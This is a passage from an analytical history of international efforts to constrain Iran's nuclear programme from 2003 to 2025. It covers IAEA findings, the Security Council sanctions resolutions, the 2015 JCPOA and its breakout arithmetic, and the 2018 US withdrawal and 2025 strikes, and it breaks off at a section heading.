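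On 12 September 2003 the Board declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran correct its failures by the end of October. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted the centrifuge tests, a laser enrichment programme and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's November 2003 report listed these and other violations and accused Iran of a "policy of concealment". It also said there was no evidence so far of a weapons programme.

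American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. If they were right, Iran made its most important concession two years before the Board's finding. At the time, it faced inspectors with hard evidence, a Board deadline and an American army that had just occupied Iraq.

### A suspension in return for delay

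The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran on 21 October 2003, ten days before the Board's deadline. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, sign an Additional Protocol and cooperate fully with the IAEA. In return, the ministers said that if Iran kept these promises, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt explains that people took this to mean the three governments would not seek a referral to the Security Council in November. He considers Iran's promises the main reason the Board did not report Iran then.

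The United States still wanted a referral, but the Europeans were opposed, so it would have had to force a vote and might well have lost. On 26 November the Board adopted by consensus a resolution that deplored Iran's breaches but made no finding of non-compliance. It passed five more resolutions on Iran before making that finding.

The two sides soon disagreed about what Iran had suspended. Iran went on making centrifuge parts, and in mid-2004 it openly resumed production after the Board criticised it. A second, much more specific agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, suspended the manufacture, import, assembly, installation, testing and operation of centrifuges for as long as negotiations lasted. The IAEA sealed the equipment.

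The suspension delayed enrichment. Iran had first fed gas into a centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003 and was testing ten linked machines by August. After the suspension began that November, it fed no gas into centrifuges for 27 months. It had planned to fill the pilot plant with about 1,000 machines by the end of 2003 and start installing centrifuges in the main plant in early 2005, but in February 2006 it was only preparing to run a cascade of 20. Iran would probably have missed its own deadlines anyway, because centrifuges are difficult to run, but it is reasonable to credit the suspension with a delay of about two years.

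Iran also applied the Additional Protocol as if it were in force, although its parliament never ratified it, and let inspectors visit some military sites. With this access, the IAEA confirmed much of Iran's account of its uranium conversion and laser work.

During the suspension, Iran kept building a conversion plant at Esfahan to turn uranium ore concentrate into the gas used in centrifuges. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told officials that talking to the Europeans had created a calm environment in which to finish the plant.

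### Why the suspension ended

Iran regarded the suspension as voluntary and temporary, while the Europeans wanted it to become permanent. According to an issue brief by Langenbach, the Europeans demanded "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme and urged it to give up enrichment. Iran cited its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT.

In March 2005 Iran offered to start with no more than about 3,000 centrifuges, under close inspection. The Europeans did not accept the offer, and the United States opposed any enrichment in Iran. Iran passed that number within about three years, under less inspection than it had offered. The refusal looks like a mistake in hindsight, though a plant that size would have given Iran practice in the skills that worried other governments.

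On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart the conversion plant. Four days later the Europeans offered trade, nuclear fuel and political cooperation if Iran made a binding commitment not to enrich. Iran rejected the offer as an insult and began converting uranium on 8 August. The outgoing government had announced the restart just before Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was far more hostile to the talks than his predecessor, became president. By early 2006 the plant had made about 85 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enough for several bombs if Iran had enriched all of it to weapon grade.

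### The finding of 24 September 2005

Once Iran resumed conversion, the Europeans joined the United States in seeking a referral. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, they first proposed sending the case to the Security Council immediately. Russia and China objected, and several other governments wanted more time for diplomacy. The sponsors removed the immediate referral. They also dropped a deadline for ElBaradei's next report because they feared it would lose them votes.

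The Board adopted the weaker text by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 members abstaining, including Russia and China. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in the resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), but put off deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the Council. It also found that Iran's concealment, and the resulting lack of confidence in Iran's intentions, raised questions within the Council's competence.

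The finding rested on violations that ElBaradei had listed 22 months earlier. In the resolution, the Board acknowledged "good progress" in correcting them. The main change since his list was that Iran had resumed uranium conversion, which its safeguards agreement allowed. Iran could therefore argue with some justice that the Board was punishing it for ending a voluntary suspension.

Spies (2007) went further in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, arguing that Iran's breaches did not meet the legal criteria for a report to the Council. That argument is much harder to accept, because the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. The delay made the finding look more political, but Iran had hidden enrichment and plutonium work for many years.

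### The referral and Iran's reply

The United States and its allies held back again in November 2005 to allow more time for diplomacy. Russia was offering Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil. But on 3 January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research, and a week later it broke the IAEA's seals in front of inspectors. The Europeans called a special meeting of the Board.

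Inspectors had also found reasons to suspect military work. Iran had shown them a 15-page document describing how to cast uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. Iran said its foreign suppliers had provided the document without being asked. The IAEA also had information about alleged studies of uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called the allegations baseless.

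Russia and China now agreed to a referral, on condition that the Security Council take no action until after the Board's regular meeting in March. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 to refer Iran (Kerr, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Libya, which the Board had reported to the Council two years earlier, was among the five countries that abstained.

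Iran responded almost at once. Its parliament had passed a law in November requiring the government to end voluntary cooperation and restart enrichment if the Board referred the case, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). Ahmadinejad gave the order on 5 February, and the next day Iran told the IAEA that it would no longer apply the Additional Protocol. By 12 February the agency had removed the seals and cameras that the basic safeguards agreement did not require.

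On 11 February Iran fed gas into a single centrifuge, and four days later into a cascade of ten. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that inspectors could still monitor enrichment at the pilot plant but could no longer effectively monitor centrifuge research elsewhere. They had lost that ability in January, when Iran broke the seals on its centrifuge parts. Looking for undeclared sites then became much harder when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

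### What the Security Council demanded

An American official told Kerr that Washington planned for the Council to issue a statement, then make the IAEA's demands legally binding, and then impose sanctions by mid- to late summer. Each step took weeks or months of bargaining with Russia and China. The Council issued the statement on 29 March, made the demands binding on 31 July and imposed the first sanctions on 23 December.

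Resolution 1696 ordered Iran under Chapter VII to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, by 31 August. Until then, Iran had been legally free to enrich under safeguards. RFE/RL reported that the Europeans and the United States had wanted sanctions to follow automatically if Iran missed the deadline. Russia and China insisted that the Council discuss the matter again first, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts weakened Iran resolution* (2006).

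Six governments, including Russia and China, had also offered Iran a package of incentives in June. Iran replied on 22 August that it was ready to negotiate, but it did not agree to suspend enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Iran Rejects Security Council Demand*).

The table shows what followed. The centrifuge figures come from the IAEA's regular reports and are the numbers of machines enriching uranium at Natanz around each date.

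| Resolution | Vote | Main new measures | What Russia and China removed or weakened | Centrifuges enriching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (31 July 2006) | 14–1, Qatar against | Binding order to suspend enrichment and reprocessing | Automatic sanctions | 164 |
| 1737 (23 December 2006) | 15–0 | Ban on sensitive nuclear and missile supplies, and asset freezes on 10 organisations and 12 people | A compulsory travel ban, and limits on work at Bushehr, a power reactor that Russia was building | 328 |
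| 1747 (24 March 2007) | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, and 28 more asset freezes, including Bank Sepah | A travel ban, and limits on export credits | 328, with about 1,300 more in the main plant by mid-April |
| 1803 (3 March 2008) | 14–0, Indonesia abstaining | Travel ban on five people, and a wider ban on goods with nuclear uses | Asset freezes on two large banks, replaced by a call for vigilance | About 3,000 |
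| 1835 (27 September 2008) | 15–0 | None, only a call to obey the earlier resolutions | All new sanctions | About 3,800 |
| 1929 (9 June 2010) | 12–2, Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons, ban on tests of nuclear-capable missiles, 40 more organisations with frozen assets, and a panel of experts | Sanctions on oil, gas and the central bank | About 3,900, with 8,500 installed |

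In mid-2009 Iran had about 4,900 machines enriching uranium, but the number then dropped by roughly a fifth. Breakdowns contributed to the drop, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, very probably did too. Iran had still accumulated about 2.4 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by May 2010, enough for about two bombs if enriched further. In February 2010 it had also begun enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

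### Fifty-two months to the first sanctions

The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran 52 months after the exposure of Natanz and Arak. The Board took 37 of those months to reach a finding and another four to refer the case. The Council then took almost 11 months to act, compared with 44 months for North Korea after its 2003 referral.

Iran gained most of its enrichment capacity after the first 52 months. It had 328 centrifuges running when the Council adopted Resolution 1737, and added about 3,600 in the next three and a half years. For much of the earlier period, Iran had kept its machines idle under the deal with the Europeans. The long wait for a finding therefore did less harm than one might expect from the dates, although Iran used the time to finish its conversion plant.

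Goldschmidt has proposed a standing Council resolution that would require any non-compliant state that does not cooperate fully to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Such a rule could have legally required Iran to suspend these activities up to ten months before Resolution 1696. But Iran disobeyed that resolution and later ones, so an earlier order would probably have changed little by itself.

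The early sanctions were too narrow to outweigh what Iran gained from enrichment. They made centrifuge parts and materials harder to buy, but Iran could still sell its oil and import most goods. In December 2007 the United States concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, which weakened the case for heavier penalties. By September 2008 Russia was in a dispute with the West over its war in Georgia and refused any new sanctions.

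Two developments made the last resolution possible. In September 2009 Iran admitted to building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, shortly before Western leaders revealed it. In October it provisionally agreed to send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for research reactor fuel, then backed out. Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to accept a similar exchange in May 2010, but by then 1,200 kg was about half of the stockpile, and Iran intended to continue enriching to 20%. The United States still pursued sanctions, and Brazil and Turkey voted against them.

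### Did the referral backfire?

Critics of the referral can point to Iran's warnings and later actions. According to DW, Javad Vaidi, who led Iran's delegation at the Board meeting, said his government now had to begin "full-scale enrichment". In March 2007, days after Resolution 1747, Iran stopped applying the rule that required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It later used this to justify its silence about Fordow, although the IAEA said Iran could not drop the rule on its own.

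The inspectors clearly lost access because of the referral, but it is much less likely that the referral caused the growth in enrichment. By early 2003, Iran had already planned for more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It restarted conversion before the Board made its finding, and broke the seals on its centrifuges before the referral. The vote gave Ahmadinejad a popular reason to go ahead with, and perhaps speed up, a programme that Iran had already decided to resume.

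A related criticism is that the Council chose the wrong demand. Findlay calls the IAEA's reports on the ordered suspension "pointless" because Iran had said from the outset that it would never accept such limits. Iran had accepted them for about two years, but as a voluntary step during negotiations. By making suspension a legal duty and a condition for full negotiations, the Council asked Iran to give up its main bargaining chip before those talks began.

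The threat of referral had been more useful than the referral itself. In 2003 it helped the Europeans obtain a suspension and wider inspections, when Iran also feared an American attack. By August 2005 American forces were tied down in Iraq, oil prices were rising, and Iran could expect Russia and China to soften any penalty. Iran restarted the conversion plant despite the continuing threat of referral.

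Supporters of the referral have a stronger case when they point to its effect on other governments. Unlike North Korea in 2003, Iran faced a Council that could agree on binding measures, and Russia and China voted for all six resolutions. Resolution 1929 noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, which helped American and European officials justify their own oil and banking sanctions. Russia cited the resolution when it cancelled its sale of S-300 air-defence missiles to Iran in September 2010, although the resolution's wording did not clearly cover them.

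## Iran, 2010–2018: oil and banking sanctions and the 2015 agreement

The Security Council added no further sanctions on Iran after Resolution 1929 of June 2010 because Russia and China would not support them. The United States and the European Union used their own laws instead, and within three years they had shut Iran out of most international banking and halved its oil exports. Iran kept adding centrifuges until November 2013. By then, the United States had accepted that Iran could keep some. Under the July 2015 agreement, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was observing the agreement's main limits when the United States withdrew in May 2018.

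### Making foreign banks choose

Most banks outside the United States handle dollar payments through an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. Under an American law of July 2010, a foreign bank could lose these accounts, and with them its access to dollars, if it dealt with Iranian organisations under UN sanctions or did significant business with the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, according to Mondaq's *US sanctions on Iran 2012 year in review*. Such measures are called secondary sanctions, because they penalise foreigners for trade with Iran that their own governments may allow. They also made being on a UN sanctions list far more damaging for Iranian companies.

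In November 2011 the IAEA published its most detailed account yet of Iran's suspected weapons work. A month later, Congress extended the threat of sanctions to banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which handled oil payments. The Federal Register's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2012) shows that sales of food, medicine and medical devices were exempt. A country could also protect its banks by substantially reducing its purchases of Iranian oil, and the Congressional Research Service (2012) reported that Japan and others cut their purchases to comply.

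The EU had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports. On 23 January 2012, citing the IAEA's findings, it banned imports of Iranian oil and froze the Iranian central bank's assets in Europe. It let existing contracts run until 1 July (Council of the EU, 2012). In March it required SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network banks use to send payment instructions, to cut off the Iranian banks under EU sanctions. There were about 30 of them, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

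The embargo also banned insurance for Iranian oil cargoes, a less prominent measure that caused much of the drop in Iran's exports outside Europe. European firms insured about 95% of the world's tankers, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). When the ban took effect in July 2012, Iran's exports fell below 1 million barrels a day. They partly recovered after Japan, South Korea and India offered government guarantees for the ships, and China and India accepted an Iranian insurer.

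Iran's oil exports fell from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2011 to just under 1.3 million in 2013, according to *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015). Its oil revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to at most $69 billion in 2012, and probably to less than that, because some buyers demanded discounts or could not pay in a currency that Iran could spend freely. Oil had supplied half or more of the government's revenue.

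China had helped keep oil sanctions out of the Council's resolutions, but its purchases of Iranian oil fell by 21% in 2012, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran sanctions the year in review*. European purchases fell by 78%. The United States could get around a veto in this way only because so much world trade depended on dollars and American banks.

The sanctions also hurt ordinary Iranians. The rial lost more than half its value against the dollar, and inflation passed 30%. Some patients could not get imported medicines because many banks refused to process even legal payments.

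### More centrifuges, despite sanctions and sabotage

Iran had about 3,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in June 2010. By November 2013 it had roughly 10,000 enriching and about 9,000 more installed but not yet in use. Its stock of low-enriched uranium gas had almost tripled, to about 7 tonnes. There is no sign in these figures that three years of economic pressure had slowed the programme.

Sabotage had not stopped the programme from growing either. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran and most outside observers blamed Israel. These attacks and the earlier Stuxnet worm may have slowed the programme's growth, but it still more than doubled in size.

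A threat of force may have had more effect than sanctions on Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran must not accumulate enough of this material for a bomb. Iran kept producing it, but converted enough into a solid form for reactor fuel to keep its stock of uranium gas below the level Netanyahu had described.

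### The secret talks in Oman

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012, without result. They met again in March 2013, when William Burns, the US deputy secretary of state, said the United States would consider a small enrichment programme in Iran under strict inspection. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president, but Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had authorised the contact.

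In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the 2003 suspension and now promised to get sanctions lifted. The secret talks sped up after he took office in August, and on 24 November Iran signed an interim deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. In the preamble, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the six governments accepted that a final settlement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". The Security Council's order to suspend all enrichment was still legally in force, but the Council's five permanent members were now negotiating over how much enrichment to allow.

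Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted its stock of gas enriched to 20%, and installed no more centrifuges. It also halted the main work on the Arak reactor and let inspectors into its enrichment plants every day. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments, and relief from some sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars.

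The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. A paper from the Senate Energy Committee put Iran's oil shipments at 1.0 to 1.1 million barrels a day during the negotiations, which the parties extended twice. Iran gave up its most worrying activity early, but the remaining sanctions still gave it a strong reason to finish the talks.

### The limits and how long they lasted

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. Its main terms are in the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and in *Annex I*, the technical annex published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

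| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Enrichment with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges | 10 years |
| Fordow | No uranium on site, and 1,044 centrifuges, mostly idle | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None, except to make isotopes for medicine and industry | 15 years |
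| Arak | A redesigned reactor that makes little plutonium, with its used fuel sent abroad | Lifetime of the reactor |
| Centrifuge rotors | IAEA inventory and monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |
| Additional Protocol | Applied provisionally, with Iran to seek ratification within 8 years | No end date once ratified |
| Weapons design work | None, including computer models of nuclear explosions | No end date |

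At Arak, Iran had to remove the original reactor's core vessel and fill its openings with concrete. That reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The planned replacement would have produced less than a kilogram of plutonium-239 in each fuel cycle of about 250 days, mixed with other isotopes that make it less suitable for weapons.

The enrichment limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months in 2013. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) gives the breakout time under the limits as at least a year, for ten years.

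A rough calculation shows how the limits achieved this. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and a first-generation Iranian centrifuge supplied about 0.85 units a year. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units, assuming the bomb needs 25 kg of uranium-235. A 300 kg stockpile accounts for about 900 of those units, which leaves 4,500. The 5,060 centrifuges could supply about 4,300 units a year, so Iran would have needed just over a year.

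In late 2013 Iran had so much low-enriched uranium that it needed only about 1,100 more separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Its 10,000 operating centrifuges could have done that work in under two months. Cutting only the number of centrifuges, to 5,060, would have raised this breakout time to about three months, while cutting only the stockpile would have raised it to about six. Cutting the stockpile mattered more, but reaching a year took both cuts. These figures exclude the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon.

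### Access to suspicious sites

Under the 2015 agreement, inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily and use instruments that measured enrichment continuously. But Iran's earlier violations had mostly happened at sites it had not declared, so the negotiators also set a timetable for resolving disputes over access to such sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the eight parties to the deal had up to 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

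North Korea had refused a special inspection in 1993 and faced no deadline to comply. Iran could still have refused access after 24 days, but doing so would have openly breached the 2015 agreement, which had brought it sanctions relief. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Iran probably could have removed computers, documents or small equipment in that time, but traces of uranium are much harder to remove, as samples from the Kalaye workshop had shown in 2003.

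### Closing the file on past weapons work

On the day of the agreement, the IAEA and Iran signed a separate "road map" for settling questions about Iran's past weapons work. Iran had until 15 October to do its part, and Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, had until 15 December to give his final assessment. Five months before they knew what Amano would conclude, the six governments promised in the JCPOA to propose a Board resolution "with a view to closing the issue".

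In his report of 2 December, Amano assessed that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. He had found no credible sign of such work after 2009. According to Findlay, Amano also reported that some Iranian explanations were implausible and that the IAEA could not establish what had happened at Parchin, a military base where it suspected tests with high explosives. Amano did not use the words "non-compliance" or "breach". Unusually, he did not say that the agency would keep investigating the unresolved points.

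On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter, noting that both sides had completed the road map on schedule. It did not declare that Iran had answered every question. To get sanctions relief, Iran had to take part in the process but did not have to give a convincing account.

Critics thought this was a serious mistake, because inspectors need to know which people, workshops and materials a past programme involved to notice if it restarts. Their case grew stronger in 2018, when Israeli agents stole a large archive of weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The archive showed that Iran had kept detailed records of work whose purpose it denied.

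It was sensible for the governments that made the deal to prioritize limits on current enrichment over a full confession. A confession would have humiliated Khamenei, who had said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons, and Iraq's experience suggested that admissions would prompt more demands. But the governments could have kept the inquiry open after sanctions relief began, at some risk that Iran would refuse the deal. By agreeing to close it, they gave up an established way of pressing Iran for answers.

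### How snapback worked

The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA unanimously on 20 July 2015, in Resolution 2231. The United States wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions resolution. The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so that sanctions would return if the vote failed. The procedure, known as snapback, had these steps:

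1. A party that thought Iran was breaking the deal complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then had another 15 days. The board's opinion was not binding.
3. If the advisory board gave an opinion, the Commission had up to 5 more days to consider it.
4. A party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". This started a 30-day clock.
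5. Council members had 10 days to propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did, the Council's president had to propose one.
6. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within the 30 days, the six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT.

The whole process took about 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. The United States, Britain or France could start the process and then veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief. Germany could also start it, but had no veto and would have needed other members to defeat the resolution. Russia could vote for the resolution, but could not use its veto to preserve the relief, because a veto can only defeat a resolution.

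Iran's sanctions relief continued unless a party to the deal made a formal complaint, whereas the relief offered to Iraq in Resolution 1284 needed regular renewal votes. This gave companies somewhat more reason to sign contracts with Iran. Snapback also did not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when signed.

One weakness of snapback was that it restored all six UN resolutions at once, which was disproportionate for a small violation. Iran had also said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing the deal. Governments could respond to lesser breaches by withholding some of their own commitments, but the UN had no intermediate penalty. The second weakness was that snapback expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Britain, France and Germany used it just before then.

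### The inspectors' record to May 2018

Iran dismantled more than 13,000 centrifuges and put them into storage under IAEA seal. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had completed the first set of steps under the agreement, and the UN, EU and American nuclear sanctions ended or lapsed the same day. The United States kept its own ban on most trade with Iran, and many European banks avoided business with Iran for fear of breaking it.

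Oil sales recovered quickly. EIA's *Iran has produced and exported less crude oil since sanctions announcement* (2018) put exports at just under 2.4 million barrels a day in the first four months of 2018, close to the 2011 level.

Amano's quarterly reports to the Board show that Iran stayed within its limits on centrifuges and enrichment level. In May 2018 it held about 124 kg of enriched uranium, below the limit of roughly 203 kg (the amount of uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas). Twice in 2016 Iran held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, the amount the parties had estimated it needed, but it shipped the excess abroad and nobody treated this as grounds for snapback.

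Amano also urged Iran to be more prompt and forthcoming about some visits under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA was still assessing whether Iran had any undeclared material, which takes years even in cooperative countries. It had very strong evidence that Iran observed the limits at its declared plants, but necessarily weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

### Why Iran agreed

Supporters of sanctions say that economic damage forced Iran to negotiate. *Implications of Sustained Low Oil Prices on Iran*, a 2015 Columbia University paper, describes the sanctions as a "massive shock" and finds that they hurt Iran much more than the later fall in oil prices. Rouhani campaigned on ending the sanctions, and Iran's negotiators insisted above all on relief for oil and banking. Iran seems unlikely to have shipped out its uranium stockpile and dismantled thousands of working centrifuges without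 that relief.

Iran had offered to cap enrichment in March 2005, before it faced any UN sanctions or an oil embargo, so the sanctions do not explain why it accepted a cap in principle. Under heavy sanctions in 2012, Iran still would not give up enrichment. Talks progressed only after the United States agreed to consider allowing some enrichment, and the final deal allowed more centrifuges than Iran had proposed as a starting number in 2005.

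Rouhani, elected president in 2013, wanted an agreement and brought in a team able to negotiate one. The interim deal came less than four months after he took office. However, Khamenei had approved the Oman talks before the election, and Rouhani won partly because of public anger about the economy. His election probably made the deal faster, and perhaps better drafted, but his victory was partly a result of the same economic pressure.

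Iran probably wanted sanctions relief badly enough to reverse much of what it had built since 2006, but only because it could keep some enrichment and say that it had not surrendered. The sanctions gave the United States and Europe something valuable to offer, but Iran would not accept it while they demanded an end to enrichment.

### The argument over expiry dates

The best criticism of the JCPOA concerned its end dates. After eight years, Iran could begin making two types of advanced centrifuge without rotors, up to 200 of each a year, and after ten years it could make complete ones. After 15 years it could enrich any amount of uranium to any level, under inspection. President Barack Obama conceded in April 2015 that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. Iran would then have had an industrial enrichment programme with international approval.

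Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, but the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level ran until January 2031. Between those dates, restoring UN sanctions over a breach of the limits would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

Supporters answered that a ten- or fifteen-year restriction was better than none, and that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that no other NPT member faced. Closer monitoring and the ban on weapons design work would also have outlasted the caps. Critics replied that more pressure would have produced better terms. The record up to 2015 offers little support for this, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew throughout the years of heaviest pressure. But nobody can know what Iran would have conceded after another two or three years of lost oil sales.

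The expiry dates were never tested, because President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement, more than five years before the first changes to the nuclear limits were due.

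## Iran, 2018–2026: restored sanctions, air strikes and lost access

When the United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, Iran held about 124 kg of low-enriched uranium, and inspectors could visit its enrichment plants every day. Seven years later, Iran had nearly 10 tonnes of enriched uranium, including enough near-weapon-grade material for about ten bombs. Israel and the United States then bombed the plants. Inspectors have not returned to them since, and the IAEA does not know where the uranium is.

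### The American withdrawal

Trump objected that the agreement had expiry dates and did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported abroad. He restored American sanctions in August and November 2018. His administration set twelve conditions for a new deal, including a complete end to enrichment, which Iran had refused even under the heavy sanctions of 2012. The United States exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil from the sanctions until May 2019. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in early 2018 to roughly half a million in 2020.

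Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement and wanted Iran to keep receiving the agreement's benefits. They set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods. European firms did far more business in America than in Iran and would not risk American secondary sanctions. These sanctions had reinforced Europe's embargo in 2012, but now they thwarted European policy.

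Iran kept to the main limits for another year. It then began to exceed them one at a time, promising to reverse each step if it got the sanctions relief it was owed.

| Date | What Iran did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile limit, then enriched to 4.5% | The United States ended its oil exemptions |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | European efforts to protect trade had failed |
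| January 2020 | Renounced all limits on centrifuge numbers | An American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% | Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's extra monitoring | A deadline set by Iran's parliament for sanctions relief passed |
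| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% | An explosion damaged the Natanz plant |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 IAEA cameras | The Board criticised Iran over undeclared sites |
| Late 2024 | Announced a fourfold rise in its output of 60% uranium | The Board censured Iran again |

The American withdrawal is by far the best explanation for Iran's first few steps, which were small and easy to undo, but it explains the later ones less well. Joe Biden, who became president in January 2021, wanted to rejoin the agreement, and Iran started enriching uranium to 60% while negotiators were meeting in Vienna. The two sides came close to a deal in 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into undeclared uranium, as the Board had closed an earlier inquiry in 2015.

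The US withdrawal was meant to secure longer and stricter limits, but it led to the loss of the existing ones. Iran's breakout time had been about a year. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put it at one or two weeks. By then Iran still had its centrifuges, and the economic pressure had eased because it was again exporting around 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it to China.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

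The inquiry that Iran wanted closed grew out of the weapons archive that Israeli agents stole in 2018. Netanyahu used the archive to identify a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and samples the IAEA took there in early 2019 contained particles of processed uranium. Inspectors later investigated three other places. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe this as the agency's second major investigation of secret nuclear work in Iran, after a pause from 2015 to 2018.

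Iran kept inspectors out of two of the sites for months and suggested that saboteurs might have planted the particles, which the IAEA did not find credible. In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the Director General, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had used undeclared material at some of the sites, in an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says his report contained clear evidence of violations but none of a current secret programme.

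So the legal case against Iran rested on old nuclear work and Iran's failure to explain it. The uranium enriched to 60% was far more dangerous, but Iran had declared it and let inspectors measure it, so making it did not in itself break the safeguards agreement.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material. It also invoked paragraph 19, because the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council.

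The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan). The inspectors asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed. The inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran early that morning.

For 12 days in June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences, and killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The Iranian government reported more than 1,000 deaths in Iran, and Israel reported about 30 in Israel.

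Grossi reminded the Board that IAEA members had declared any armed attack on peaceful nuclear plants a violation of international law. Iran wanted him to go further and condemn the two governments responsible for the strikes.

### Was the finding a cover for the attack?

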